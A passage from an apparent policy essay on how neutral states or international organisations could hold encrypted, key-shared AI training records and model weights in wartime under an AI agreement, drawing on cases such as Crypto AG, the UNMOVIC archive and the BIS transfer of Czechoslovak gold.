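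| One belligerent and four of six neutrals | A or B, with any four neutrals | Any three neutrals, or A and B together |

Cryptography can enforce this compromise by nesting one sharing scheme inside another. Take the key 42 again, with arithmetic modulo 101. First split it into two numbers that add up to it, say 60 and 83, since 60 + 83 = 143, which is 42 modulo 101. A and B each receive a copy of the 60. Then treat the 83 as a secret of its own and divide it among the neutrals with Shamir's scheme and a threshold of four. This takes a random curve of degree three, for example

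$$f(x) = 83 + 10x + 3x^2 + 2x^3 \pmod{101},$$

which gives the six neutrals the shares 98, 30, 93, 97, 54 and 77. Neutrals 1 to 4 have the weights 4, −6, 4 and −1. They calculate

$$4 \cdot 98 - 6 \cdot 30 + 4 \cdot 93 - 97 = 487,$$

which is 83 modulo 101. Whichever belligerent made the request adds its 60 and gets 42.

If all six neutrals conspire, they learn only the 83, and they can't infer anything about the key from it without the 60. A belligerent with the 60 also learns nothing about the key until four neutrals help. The two layers also work with threshold decryption, so the parties can still open one record at a time.

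The extra layer protects less against B than it first appears to, because B has the 60 from the beginning and needs only four neutrals during the war, as many as if the neutrals decided alone. The layer does keep out the neutrals themselves, and any outside power that has corrupted them but has no belligerent's component. A depositor worried mainly about its enemy would have to ask for a higher threshold among the neutrals, which would make loss and blocking more likely.

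A and B could also agree to keep the evidence hidden by never making a request. This may be worth accepting between two states that want to end a war. In an AI agreement with many members, the others might object, and they could ask for a copy of the 60 to go to one of them as well. The choice among these rules depends partly on what the depositor will accept. Requiring one belligerent and four neutrals seems best in theory, because it denies the guilty side a veto without letting neutrals act on their own, but a government that rejects it may still agree to mutual consent.

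### What should trigger an opening

No key-sharing scheme can check whether the agreed trigger has occurred, so the custodians can only promise to wait for it before opening the records. That promise works better if they can easily tell whether the event has happened.

An armistice is public, dated and signed, and it comes early enough for the records to influence the peace talks. But fighting can resume. The attacks on Iran, for example, stopped in June 2025 and began again eight months later. If custodians had released records during that pause, the enemy could have studied them before the new attacks. A six-month waiting period would not have prevented this, because it would have expired about two months before the attacks resumed.

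Custodians could safely honour a joint request from the belligerents at any time, as it needs no judgement from anyone else. But if a joint request were the only way to open the records, either side could block access by refusing to join, and the parties may have designed the sharing scheme to remove that veto.

A tribunal could order the records opened over the objections of the accused. The governments would have to accept its authority before the war. They would also have to agree on how to fill empty seats, because otherwise a guilty government could stall the case by refusing to appoint a judge. Finally, they would have to decide how much evidence the accuser must bring. If the tribunal requires proof of a violation before it opens the records, the accuser may be unable to provide it without the records themselves. A lower standard, such as a request from either side once the fighting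 has stopped, would avoid this.

If the records open on a fixed date, nobody has to certify or agree to anything on the day. A fixed date would have prevented the deadlock over Iran's recordings, whose release depended on reviving a political deal. The danger is that the war may still be going on when the date arrives. Negotiators could limit the damage by giving different records different dates, for example two years for logs of chip use and six for weights, whose military value falls as newer models replace them. Separate keys for each record make this easy to arrange.

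Negotiators could combine these triggers. Custodians would honour a joint request at any time and a tribunal's order after a ceasefire. Otherwise, they would open the records on a fixed date unless five of the six neutrals voted to postpone it by a year because of continued fighting. A guilty government would then need five votes for each delay. It could still persuade three neutrals to withhold their shares, but those neutrals would be openly breaking the treaty rather than failing to reach a decision.

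Somebody still has to certify that the trigger has occurred. Clipper's escrow agents relied on a certificate from the police, who were also requesting the keys. A separate office could certify the end of a war, but if custodians may act only on its certificate, a belligerent can keep the records sealed by capturing or closing that office. It seems safer to let each custodian judge independently, against written criteria, whether the war has stopped. An opening would then require four separate judgements, and one mistaken or corrupt custodian would not matter.

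### Wars without an end and states without a successor

The criteria for opening the records should not depend on a peace treaty. North and South Korea stopped fighting under an armistice in 1953 but have never signed a peace treaty, so a rule that required one would still keep records from that war sealed after more than 70 years. Custodians could instead use a practical test, such as a full year without large-scale attacks, and set a final date that applies even if the fighting never fully stops.

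Under the rule that requires one belligerent and four neutrals, the records can still be opened if the depositor's government collapses, because the other belligerent has its own copy of the component. It is more troubling if A wins the war and B's government disappears, because A may then hold the only copy left. If A also broke the AI agreement, it will never ask anyone to open its records. Under a mutual-consent rule, the fall of either government would seal the records permanently unless that government had passed its component to a successor.

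The parties could prepare for this by separately splitting the complete key among the six neutrals, with any five shares enough to open the records. These shares would be for use only if a belligerent no longer had a functioning government. If each share has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least five leak is about 0.006 per cent. But any five neutrals could then open the records at any time, whatever the treaty allowed, and B would have another group to pressure. A depositor might reasonably prefer the risk that the records stay sealed permanently.

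When a custodian state disappears, the others should replace it quickly, because a 4-of-6 group becomes a 4-of-5 group and the chance of permanent loss rises from 1.6 to 8.1 per cent. The survivors can transfer the secret to a new group as long as four of them still have their shares. IANA starts planning to reissue its recovery shares once holders have lost more than one. In a war, custodians should probably act after the first loss, because the same offensive may reach a second custodian within weeks.

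If a belligerent conquers a custodian, speed matters even more, because the captured share stays useful until enough of the other old holders have erased theirs. The conqueror might also claim the seat as the custodian's legal successor. The treaty should therefore name a replacement for each custodian in advance and provide that a custodian loses its seat when a belligerent occupies its territory.

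## Could a neutral state hold the records?

If a release rule relies on six neutrals, the parties must find six states willing to stay out of the war and keep a secret. International law gives such states some protection, but the main treaties date from 1907 and 1961, and neither mentions holding sealed military data for two enemies.

### What the law of neutrality covers

The *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907) declares neutral territory inviolable, so a belligerent may not send troops to seize an archive there. Under Article 10, a neutral that fights off such an attempt commits no hostile act, but the convention does not oblige anyone to help the neutral do so.

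The rules closest to custody concern telegraphs and radio. Article 3 bars a belligerent from setting up a radio station or similar apparatus on neutral soil to communicate with its forces. It also bars a belligerent from using a station that it set up there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to public messages. Article 5 requires the neutral state to prevent both.

If A builds its own vault in a neutral country, with a private line that carries weekly deposits from its military data centres, B could argue that the vault is a forbidden installation. The argument seems weak, since an archive does not direct troops. The parties can easily avoid it by having the neutral own the equipment and having A send its deposits by courier or over public networks, which Article 8 allows a neutral to leave open to belligerents.

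Under Article 9, a neutral that restricts exports or the use of its cables must apply the restriction impartially to both belligerents, so if it blocked A's deposits, it would have to block B's as well. The article does not cover storage, but a neutral that offered a vault to A and refused one to B would still look partial.

The convention also applies only if every belligerent has joined it. Many lawyers think custom makes its main rules binding on all states, but a government that wanted to ignore them could cite this condition.

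### Whether custody is a neutral act

No treaty settles whether a neutral state could hold the records. A custodian can argue that it offers both sides the same service, cannot read what it holds, and gives neither side a military advantage. That argument weakens in two situations.

A might ask the neutral to return its records. If an attack had destroyed A's data centres, a stored snapshot could replace the lost model, and a neutral that sent it back would be resupplying A's forces. Article 7 does not require neutrals to stop arms exports, but in this case the neutral's own government would be supplying the goods. The treaty could forbid returns during the war. If A encrypted its deposits with the custodians' public key, it also could not read a returned copy without their help.

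The records could also be opened while the fighting continues, if the release rule sets a fixed date. The custodian would then be helping B's inspectors learn about A's military technology. Its best defence would be that A had agreed to this in advance, though A's wartime government might no longer accept that.

The parties could declare in their treaty that custody on equal terms does not breach neutrality. This would bind the states that signed it, but not a country that joined the war later.

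### Diplomatic archives in wartime

Embassy papers have stronger protection. Article 24 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) makes a mission's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". Denza explains in her 2009 introductory note to the convention, written for the United Nations, that the host state may not seize or inspect the archives or let a court use them. According to the abstract of her chapter *Inviolability of the Archives*, the conference added "at any time" so that the protection would continue through a war. The host state must also protect the archives from other intruders.

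Under Article 45, when two states break off relations, each must protect the other's embassy and archives, even in armed conflict. The departing state may entrust them to a third state that the host accepts. Under Article 46, a third state may also look after the interests of a country that has no embassy in the host state, if the host consents first.

This is an established way for a neutral state to hold one side's papers in a war with the other side's agreement. But the neutral keeps the papers closed on the owner's behalf, and nobody expects it to show them to the enemy. If A's training records counted as diplomatic archives, this protection would undermine the escrow, because the custodian could never open them without A's permission. A would have to waive the protection when it deposited the records.

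The records might not count as diplomatic archives. The convention protects the archives "of the mission", and the functions it lists for a mission include representing its state, negotiating and reporting. Storing AI training records doesn't fit easily among them. Embassies would be more useful for transport. A host state may not open or detain a diplomatic bag, and countries on the route must give it the same protection, so a key share could travel in one.

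Denza attributes the convention's success largely to reciprocity. Every state has diplomats abroad who may suffer if it mistreats foreign diplomats at home. Even so, Iran's revolutionary government allowed American embassy staff to be detained for over a year. Reciprocity would protect an AI archive less well, because the belligerents would not hold any of the neutral custodian's secrets in return.

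### Three collections that states keep abroad

Estonia doubted that the Vienna Convention would protect servers, so it negotiated a separate treaty. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, the Estonian lawyer Laura Kask says that her country "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out. On 20 June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement for a "data embassy", a room of Estonian servers in a Luxembourg data centre. e-Estonia (2020), the government's showcase for its digital services, lists ten datasets for backup there, including the population register, the land register and court files.

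The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the room that holds Estonia's data without the approval of Estonia's representative. The treaty presumes that approval only in a fire or similar emergency. The data count as Estonia's archives, and Luxembourg may not search or seize them. Although the room is nicknamed a "data embassy", the government states in its explanatory memorandum to the bill approving the treaty that the room is not an embassy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it.

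Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then give the data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect the data as it does its own archives and hand them only to a legal representative of Estonia. This rule would help if an enemy occupied Estonia, but Luxembourg might have to choose between an exiled government and one the occupier had installed.

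Only Estonia can read the data in its Luxembourg e-embassy or demand them back. Luxembourg is Estonia's NATO ally, so the arrangement does not show that a state would trust a neutral state. Monaco opened a similar e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

Switzerland offers a refuge for cultural property threatened by war or disaster. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Safe Haven for Cultural Property* (2022) explains that Switzerland holds the objects in trust at another state's request, under a treaty between the two governments. Third parties cannot assert any claims while the objects are in Switzerland, so only the depositing state can demand them back. The two governments can settle in their treaty who may examine the objects.

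That rule protects a museum's collection from creditors and rival owners. If it applied to AI records, it would also shut out the enemy, unless the treaty gave the enemy its own rights. Switzerland would need a new legal basis in any case, since model weights are not cultural property.

The third collection, of Guatemalan police documents, contains evidence against the state that produced it. People found the millions of old documents by chance in 2005, and many date from the country's civil war. In 2008 the Swiss foreign ministry and the Swiss Federal Archives offered to keep a digital security copy (swisspeace, *From expertise to international standard*, 2021).

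Access to such copies varies. A participant in the Swiss work says in Justice Info's *Looking to keep transitional justice archives safe?* that the Marshall Islands' authorities decide who may see the copies they deposited. He describes two other collections, which he declined to name, as pure security copies that nobody can consult. The two collections include police records, so Guatemala's copy is probably one of them.

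In May 2019 Guatemala's interior minister, Enrique Degenhart, signalled that he wanted control of the original archive, which the culture ministry had overseen for a decade. He also raised the possibility of legal action against "foreign institutions" with digital copies, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington. A ministry that took over the archive might have claimed the archive's right to recall the Swiss copy. A belligerent's next government could likewise claim its predecessor's right to recall AI records from a neutral state.

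The Swiss Federal Archives and the Guatemalan police archive have since drawn on this experience to help write the International Council on Archives' *Guiding Principles for Safe Havens for Archives at Risk* (2023). But these safe havens exist to protect an owner's documents from other people. A custodian of AI verification records would sometimes have to open the records against the owner's wishes, and would have to refuse to return them if the owner asked.

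### Crypto AG

Neutrality can also serve as cover for spying. Crypto AG made cipher machines in Switzerland from the 1950s. In 1970 American and West German intelligence secretly became its joint owners. They signed the agreement in Munich, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The company sold some customers machines with deliberately weak encryption that its owners could break.

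*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation with German and Swiss broadcasters, exposed the operation in February 2020. The newspaper counted more than 120 customer countries, in a passage quoted by SecureWorld. They included Iran, the Vatican, and both India and Pakistan. According to The Daily Beast, the Germans left at the end of 1993, but the CIA kept the company until it sold the assets in 2018.

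The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services then investigated what officials had known. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, 2020), describes a series of missed warnings. In 1977 the company's former head of research told the federal police that German and American agencies owned it and made it weaken machines for export. Army signals specialists did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, and a year later they could neither prove nor rule out the claim.

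Iran then jailed one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. After he returned in 1993 and the press covered his story, the police questioned him and 20 other current and former employees and board members. In May 1995 the police reported that they could not establish who really owned the company.

Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. Meanwhile it was collecting technical details of the weak machines so that it could break their encryption too, and it later received them with American consent. Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any one time.

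The service did not tell a defence minister until August 2019, when journalists were already investigating. Two years earlier, its director had refused to accept a written note on the subject. The company's managers believed that in the 1990s a board member had told one minister, Kaspar Villiger, who owned the company. Villiger said he had no memory of learning this, and the committee could not settle the question.

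Because the Swiss and American services had acted by agreement, the committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's actions. It criticised the Swiss service for not informing ministers, but found that the service could lawfully use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to spy on other countries. It added that Swiss law still permits this and does not require the intelligence service to treat all foreign states equally. It asked the government to weigh the political consequences before any similar operation in future.

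Experts disagree about whether the affair broke the law of neutrality. The international lawyer Oliver Diggelmann told Swissinfo that it clearly did, because Switzerland had acted as America's sidekick. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel replied that the question matters only if the authorities knew. According to the committee's findings, a few intelligence officers knew from 1993, so the answer for that period depends on whether they count as "the authorities", though a belligerent whose secrets had leaked would hardly care about that distinction.

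The fraud would be difficult to repeat with AI records. Crypto AG's customers relied on machines they could not fully check, but a depositor can encrypt its records at home with a published cipher. The custodians would still need devices to generate random numbers and store their shares, so both belligerents should test the devices first and should not let a company in the host country choose them.

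The secrecy inside the Swiss government is a more serious problem for custody. A minister could promise in good faith to guard a key share while the country's intelligence service copied it for an ally. Requiring a threshold of shares to open the records protects against one such theft, but not if the intelligence services of several custodians work with the same ally.

The Crypto AG affair also reflects poorly on Swiss record-keeping. Between 2011 and 2014 the intelligence service destroyed correspondence with foreign partner services that it should have kept. In December 2019, eight boxes of files on the company turned up at a site outside the Federal Archives, and the service's director learned that the store existed only after more than a year in office. The Federal Archives would be a more reassuring holder of verification records than the intelligence service, although both belong to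 the same state.

### Which states would qualify now

A state can be neutral in one war and a party to the next, so negotiators would have to choose custodians with particular enemies in mind. The hardest case is probably a war between the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI.

Switzerland is the obvious first candidate. Its constitution has mentioned neutrality since 1848, but the country largely adopted the European Union's sanctions after Russia attacked Ukraine, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* notes. In August 2022 Russia turned down a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. That role required Russia's consent, and custody of AI records would require consent from both belligerents.

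On 27 September 2026 Swiss voters rejected the Neutrality Initiative, which would have set a stricter rule. It would have barred sanctions against belligerents, except for United Nations sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. It would also have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. The initiative lost in every canton, with 70.1 per cent of voters against it, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026).

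Swiss Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said that Switzerland would stay neutral and keep deciding on sanctions case by case (Xinhua, *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality*, 2026). That policy is defensible, but it means China cannot know in advance whether Switzerland would join Western sanctions in a war over Taiwan. The stricter rule that voters rejected would have made this easier to predict, unless voters later changed it.

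Sweden and Finland were once natural candidates too, but Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Negotiators who had chosen both as neutral custodians in 2020 would have lost them within four years, even though neither country went to war.

Other states can claim to be neutral between the major powers, and four criteria help to compare them. A custodian should have no alliance that could draw it into the war. It should not depend on technology that a belligerent could tap or cut off. It should be unlikely to be attacked, and it should have shown that it can keep other countries' secrets. The table gives rough judgements of how each state would meet these criteria in a war between the United States and China.

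| Candidate | Alliance ties | Dependence on a belligerent's technology | Exposure to attack | Record of keeping confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | None, but joined most EU sanctions on Russia | High, mainly on the US | Low | Long service as a go-between, damaged by Crypto AG |
| Brazil | 1947 defence pact that includes the US | High, on both | Low | Mutual nuclear inspections with Argentina |
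| Singapore | None, but US forces use its bases | High, mainly on the US | High | Host of sensitive talks, little experience of custody |
| Qatar | Hosts a major US air base | High, mainly on the US | High | Experienced mediator |

Brazil looks like a stronger candidate to hold the records than its low profile in diplomacy suggests. It is far from any likely battlefield, did not join the sanctions against Russia, and belongs to the BRICS group with China. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear sites since 1991, so Brazilian officials have long experience of protecting secrets during inspections. But Brazil is also a member of the Rio Treaty, a defence pact that treats an attack on one country in the Americas as an attack on all, and the United States could invoke it.

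Singapore has good relations with both powers and hosted the first meeting between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018. It also imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022. Its main weakness is its location beside the shipping lanes that both navies would want to control.

Qatar has mediated between enemies who refused to meet, but this has not kept it safe. Iran fired missiles at the American base there in June 2025, and Israel bombed Hamas negotiators in Doha that September. The other Gulf states also rely heavily on American protection and chips. India has a disputed border with China, where soldiers on both sides died in a clash in 2020, so China would almost certainly reject India as a holder. India might be acceptable in a war between other countries.

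All four candidates in the table depend on foreign technology, but this matters less for custody than for most work with AI. A custodian needs storage drives, an offline computer and a safe, none of which has to be cutting-edge. The dependence would matter much more if the same state also ran the trusted cluster that tested the records.

Switzerland and Brazil therefore seem the best of the four in this war, but neither would be safe as the only custodian. Finding four more neutrals of similar quality would be hard.

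The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) proposes that Australia, an open ally of the United States, develop the means to verify AI agreements. Australia has no leading AI developers to favour and no advanced programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. It already hosts 21 monitoring facilities for the nuclear test-ban treaty, the third most of any country. The article concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally because of its alliance, so it suggests a role within a multilateral body.

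Lacking a domestic AI industry qualifies a state better as a peacetime inspector than as a wartime custodian. Australia, for example, might have no use for a stolen Chinese model, but its ally the United States would. Australia could still hold one of the seats reserved for America's friends, but would have to give it up if it joined the war.

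## Could an international organisation hold the records?

Finding six suitable neutral states would be hard, so negotiators may want some of the custodians to be international organisations. Such an organisation answers to many governments, and the law protects its files more clearly than it protects a neutral state's store of foreign military data. But it has no territory or troops of its own, and it often depends on outside companies for its computing.

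### What the law protects

The main treaty is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly of the United Nations (1946) adopted at its first session. Section 4 makes all documents "belonging to it or held by it" inviolable wherever they are, so it would cover records that still belonged to a belligerent. Embassy archives, by contrast, have legal protection only if they belong to the mission. Someone might argue that a crate of encrypted drives is not a document. The UN could address this by owning the drives, because Section 3 protects its property from search, requisition and confiscation by governments, courts and parliaments.

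Other sections of the convention would help with the daily work by letting the UN use codes, import equipment duty-free, and send sealed bags with the same immunity as diplomatic bags. UN officials are immune from prosecution for their official acts and from national service, so in principle a belligerent could not conscript an official who holds the records. When the United States joined the convention, it refused to apply the immunity from national service to its own citizens.

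An international staff is another advantage. Opening a safe could require officers from three states, two each friendly to a different belligerent and a third close to neither, so that no single country's citizens could open it. The organisation also has standing procedures for keeping archives and controlling access to them, set out in a United Nations (2007) staff bulletin, and for classifying sensitive information, set out in a companion bulletin.

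The UN would still have to store the records in some country. Its headquarters are in New York, which would be enemy territory for China in a war with the United States. American officials may not enter the headquarters district without the secretary-general's consent, but the city supplies its electricity and the US government issues the visas needed to reach it. The UN still keeps sensitive files there, and its own rules require it to do so for the restricted records of its Compensation Commission, which handled claims over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait (United Nations, 2019).

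For this war, the UN could use its offices in Geneva, Vienna or Nairobi, since the convention applies in every state that has joined it. But if Switzerland already held a key share, a second share in Geneva would add little protection against a Swiss emergency.

### The weapons inspectors' archive

The UN has held an archive of weapons secrets since 2007. It came from the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which searched Iraq for banned weapons until shortly before the American-led invasion of 2003. The Security Council then couldn't agree what to do with the commission, which carried on without substantial functions, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10*.

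The Security Council closed UNMOVIC, its weapons inspectorate for Iraq, in June 2007 with Resolution 1762, and told the secretary-general to keep the inspectorate's sensitive information under strict control. The United Nations recorded 14 votes in favour, with Russia abstaining. Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007) explains that Russia had wanted the inspectors to certify that Iraq's disarmament was complete. The dispute over what the inspectors had found was still unresolved four years after the inspections ended.

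The archive held paper, videotapes, photographs, CDs and chemical agents. A commission spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, told Arms Control Today that most documents were "sprinkled in some way" with sensitive information. Officials therefore could not lock up a few files and open the rest. AI records sealed under separate keys would be easier to divide.

The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007) sets out the access rules. Council members suggested closing "confidential" information for 30 years and "strictly confidential" information for 60. After those periods, the secretary-general would review it every five years and consult any state that had supplied it in confidence, and could then recommend its release to the Council.

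The members also wanted a way to open files early. A government or a body such as the IAEA could apply for access, giving its reasons, and a three-person committee, nominated by the secretary-general and approved by the Council, would recommend whether to grant it. Both routes end in a "non-objection procedure", in which a recommendation takes effect unless a Council member objects.

This gives all 15 members a veto, instead of only the five permanent ones. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a request, at least one would object 79 per cent of the time. The rule makes sense for bomb designs, which nearly every government wants to keep secret. For AI records, it would be close to requiring every custodian's consent, and a guilty state would need only one friendly Council member to block a request.

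The rules still seem to be in force. The United Nations (2009) issued a bulletin on the archive in July of that year and lists it as active. If the 30 years began in 2007, the first review will come in about 2037, so the main release procedure is untested. The archive's uneventful history is mildly encouraging, but no state has gone to war over its contents, and no government is waiting to use them to prove an accusation.

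An older UN collection holds the evidence that the United Nations War Crimes Commission gathered against suspected war criminals during and after the Second World War. Herzstein's *United Nations War Crimes Archives* counts 464 boxes of files and says they have been open to scholars and journalists only since November 1987. One file listed Kurt Waldheim, a former German army officer, as a suspect. Waldheim was secretary-general of the UN from 1972 to 1981, so for ten years the head of the organisation holding the files had a personal interest in one that was closed. The case became public only in 1986. A custodian should not let any single official, however senior, decide who may see the records.

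Routine events such as a move can also interrupt access to an archive. The United Nations Archives and Records Management Section closed its New York reading room on 1 June 2026 to prepare for a move and does not expect to reopen it before 2028. Staff and national delegations get priority in the meantime. Moving sealed AI records would also require witnesses from both sides and a check of every drive against its published hash.

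### Iraq's declaration goes to Washington

The Security Council was much less reliable with a document that a powerful member wanted urgently. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a 12,000-page declaration of its weapons programmes. All 15 Council members had agreed on 6 December to wait while UN experts removed anything that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The removal would take 7 to 10 days.

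Late that day, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, decided not to wait. Preston (2002), in *US Is First to Get a Copy of*, reports that over the weekend Washington won over the other four permanent members, and Powell telephoned officials in Colombia, which held the Council's presidency that month. He had just visited Colombia and announced a large increase in American military aid. A Colombian diplomat acknowledged that his government had made a "political decision" to go along, despite objections from Syria and others. Colombia had a lot to lose by refusing, though this doesn't prove that the aid bought its help.

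The Colombian ambassador then asked Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, for the document, and Blix handed it over. A Russian diplomat told the Associated Press that the Americans had taken the Council's only copy to Washington, where they would duplicate it for the other permanent members. The inspectors had their own copies to work from. The ten elected members were to get a censored version.

American officials had a reasonable defence. The five permanent members already knew how to build nuclear weapons, and the other ten had signed a treaty that limits their access to such knowledge. Iraq itself had warned that publishing the details would be dangerous. But the United States was also Iraq's chief accuser and wanted to search the declaration for omissions that would put Iraq in breach. When the Council discussed the text later that month, the American ambassador accused Iraq of deception and concealment.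 Syria's ambassador replied that the ten elected members had not received the full text and could not evaluate it, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002).

Encryption would have prevented most of this. If the Council's copy had been ciphertext and other custodians had held the key, the diplomats could not have read the discs they took home, even with a single share of the key. Iraq's foreign ministry also accused the Americans of trying to manipulate UN documents, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Disputes U.N. Decision, Inspections Intensify* (2002). A published hash would have answered that complaint, because anyone could have checked that the text coming back from Washington was the one Iraq had submitted.

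The custodians would become the weak point. A unanimous decision of 15 governments was reversed in one weekend, and a great power that can do that might also collect four of the six key shares.

### A valid order from an occupied country

In March 1939, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) helped Germany, which had just invaded Czechoslovakia, by following the instructions of its Czechoslovak depositor. Governments had set up the BIS in Basel in 1930 to handle German reparations, but it also held gold for central banks. Some of Czechoslovakia's gold was in London, in a BIS account at the Bank of England.

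German troops occupied Prague on 15 March. The next day the chancellor of the exchequer, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that the government had asked the Bank of England to consult it before making any exceptional transfers of Czechoslovak gold (Hansard, 1939). On 18 March two senior officers of the Czechoslovak National Bank signed an order for the BIS to transfer the gold to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The BIS obeyed the instructions, which were "properly signed and fully in order" according to *Czecho-Slovakia's Gold*, a newspaper account from that year. *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak monetary gold* (Michálek, 2017) puts the transfer at 1,845 bars weighing 23,087 kilograms, based on Czechoslovak archives.

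The Bank of England moved about £5.6 million of gold between two numbered BIS accounts on 21 March. The Bank admits in its own wartime history that its staff were "fairly sure" the first account was Czechoslovak and believed the second was German. The governor of the Bank of France proposed a joint protest to the head of the BIS. Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England and a member of the BIS board, refused because he thought it wrong and dangerous to put political pressure on the BIS. By the end of the month the Reichsbank had disposed of all the gold, most of it to the Belgian and Dutch central banks.

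The BIS's legal immunities protected the transfer of the gold to Germany in peacetime, but Britain set them aside once it was at war. In June Simon told Parliament that treaties of 1930 and 1936 barred the government from stopping a transfer that the BIS had ordered (Hansard (1939)). Members pressed him to try arbitration or to cancel the bank's privileges, but he saw no legal basis for either. Three months later Britain was at war, and the government decided that the full immunities no longer bound it and told the Bank of England to ignore any BIS order that seemed likely to help the enemy. Norman objected that the decision would surprise neutral states and that enemy propagandists would use it.

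Josef Malík, one of the two men who had signed the order, escaped to Paris and wrote to the president of the BIS that October, confirming that they had acted under pressure. The BIS now accepts this in its own history and calls the transfer its most controversial decision of the period. Czechoslovakia did not get its share of the recovered gold until 1982, partly because the United States had blocked the return.

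A custodian of ciphertext could obey the same kind of order with much less harm. Unlike gold, the records can be copied, so the custodian could return one copy and keep another, and the occupier would still need the key. The risk is greater for a custodian with a key share, because under the release rules discussed earlier it would honour a joint request from both belligerents at any time. If A had occupied B's capital, A could supply both signatures. The treaty should suspend joint requests while either belligerent's capital is occupied, and should require B's representatives to appear in person on neutral ground.

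Between June 1938 and June 1940, the BIS helped ship more than 140 tonnes of gold from Europe to New York, mostly for European central banks, before the fighting could reach it. Custodians could likewise copy AI records out of a threatened city. But even after declaring its neutrality, the BIS accepted 3.7 tonnes of gold that the Germans had looted from Belgium and the Netherlands and melted down to hide its origin. A custodian of AI records can be fooled in a similar way if it checks only whether a deposit looks right.

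### Hackers and suppliers

International bodies are weaker than most governments at keeping out spies. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that intruders had broken into servers with data on more than 515,000 people, including prisoners, missing people and families separated by war. The data came from at least 60 national societies, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). Silicon Republic's *Red Cross cyberattack exposes data of 515,000 ‘highly vulnerable people’* (2022) reports that the servers belonged to a Swiss company that stored data for the ICRC. The intruders had been inside for about 70 days before anyone noticed, and the ICRC had to shut down its programme for reuniting families.

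Unlike a custodian of AI records, the Red Cross needs to read and update its files every day, so it has to keep them on connected computers. If its servers had held only ciphertext, with the key elsewhere, the thieves could not have read what they took. They would still have obtained any key share stored on those servers, so custodians should keep shares on a card or a piece of paper in a safe.

Keeping a key share offline would also protect it from the kind of attack that four Russian military intelligence officers attempted in The Hague in April 2018. They parked a hire car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. The organisation was then working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Dutch military intelligence caught the officers and expelled them.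 The organisation had depended on its host country for protection, and a custodian in a poorer or less friendly country could not count on the same help.

The International Criminal Court ran into trouble with its suppliers after the United States sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025 over the court's case against Israeli leaders. The United States later sanctioned several judges, some of whom lost bank cards and accounts with American companies. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court itself. Whatever happened to that account, the court decided that relying on Microsoft was too risky, and in the autumn it confirmed that it would replace the company's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

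Governments share the court's worry. Sabin (2026) reports in *UN agency looks beyond Big Tech for AI* that the UN's development agency is starting five-country trials of AI software that does not rely solely on American cloud companies. The agency official in charge says more member states are asking where their data is kept.

A custodian with its own drives and an offline computer could avoid most of this dependence. If it rented cloud storage from a company in a belligerent state, that state could cut off access to the ciphertext but could not read it. Sanctions on individual staff are harder to avoid. An officer who can't use a bank card or board a flight may be unable to bring a key share to an opening, so each share needs at least two people who can fetch it, preferably of different nationalities.

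### Accusations of spying

A custodian can also become useless because one side stops trusting it. In June 2025 Iranian officials and state media accused the IAEA of giving Israel confidential information, including the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. The agency rejected the accusation. A few weeks earlier, it had reported that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency within a month of the first accusations, though the Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites would probably have led to that anyway.

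Iran's claim is unproven, but governments have some reason to be suspicious. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used weapons inspections by UNSCOM, UNMOVIC's predecessor, as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq's government. The inspectors' equipment and access could also help a government choose targets.

Encryption would help an honest custodian, because a custodian that cannot read the records cannot leak their contents. A hostile government could still claim that the custodian had given away its key share, and nobody can prove that a share has never been copied. But fewer shares than the threshold reveal nothing, so the accuser would have to allege that several custodians had conspired, which is harder to sustain than an accusation against a single inspector. The custodian should also not carry out inspections. If the people who hold the share never visit data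 centres or write compliance reports, they have less to leak and fewer reasons to quarrel with the depositor.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Relevant experience | Who could obstruct it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
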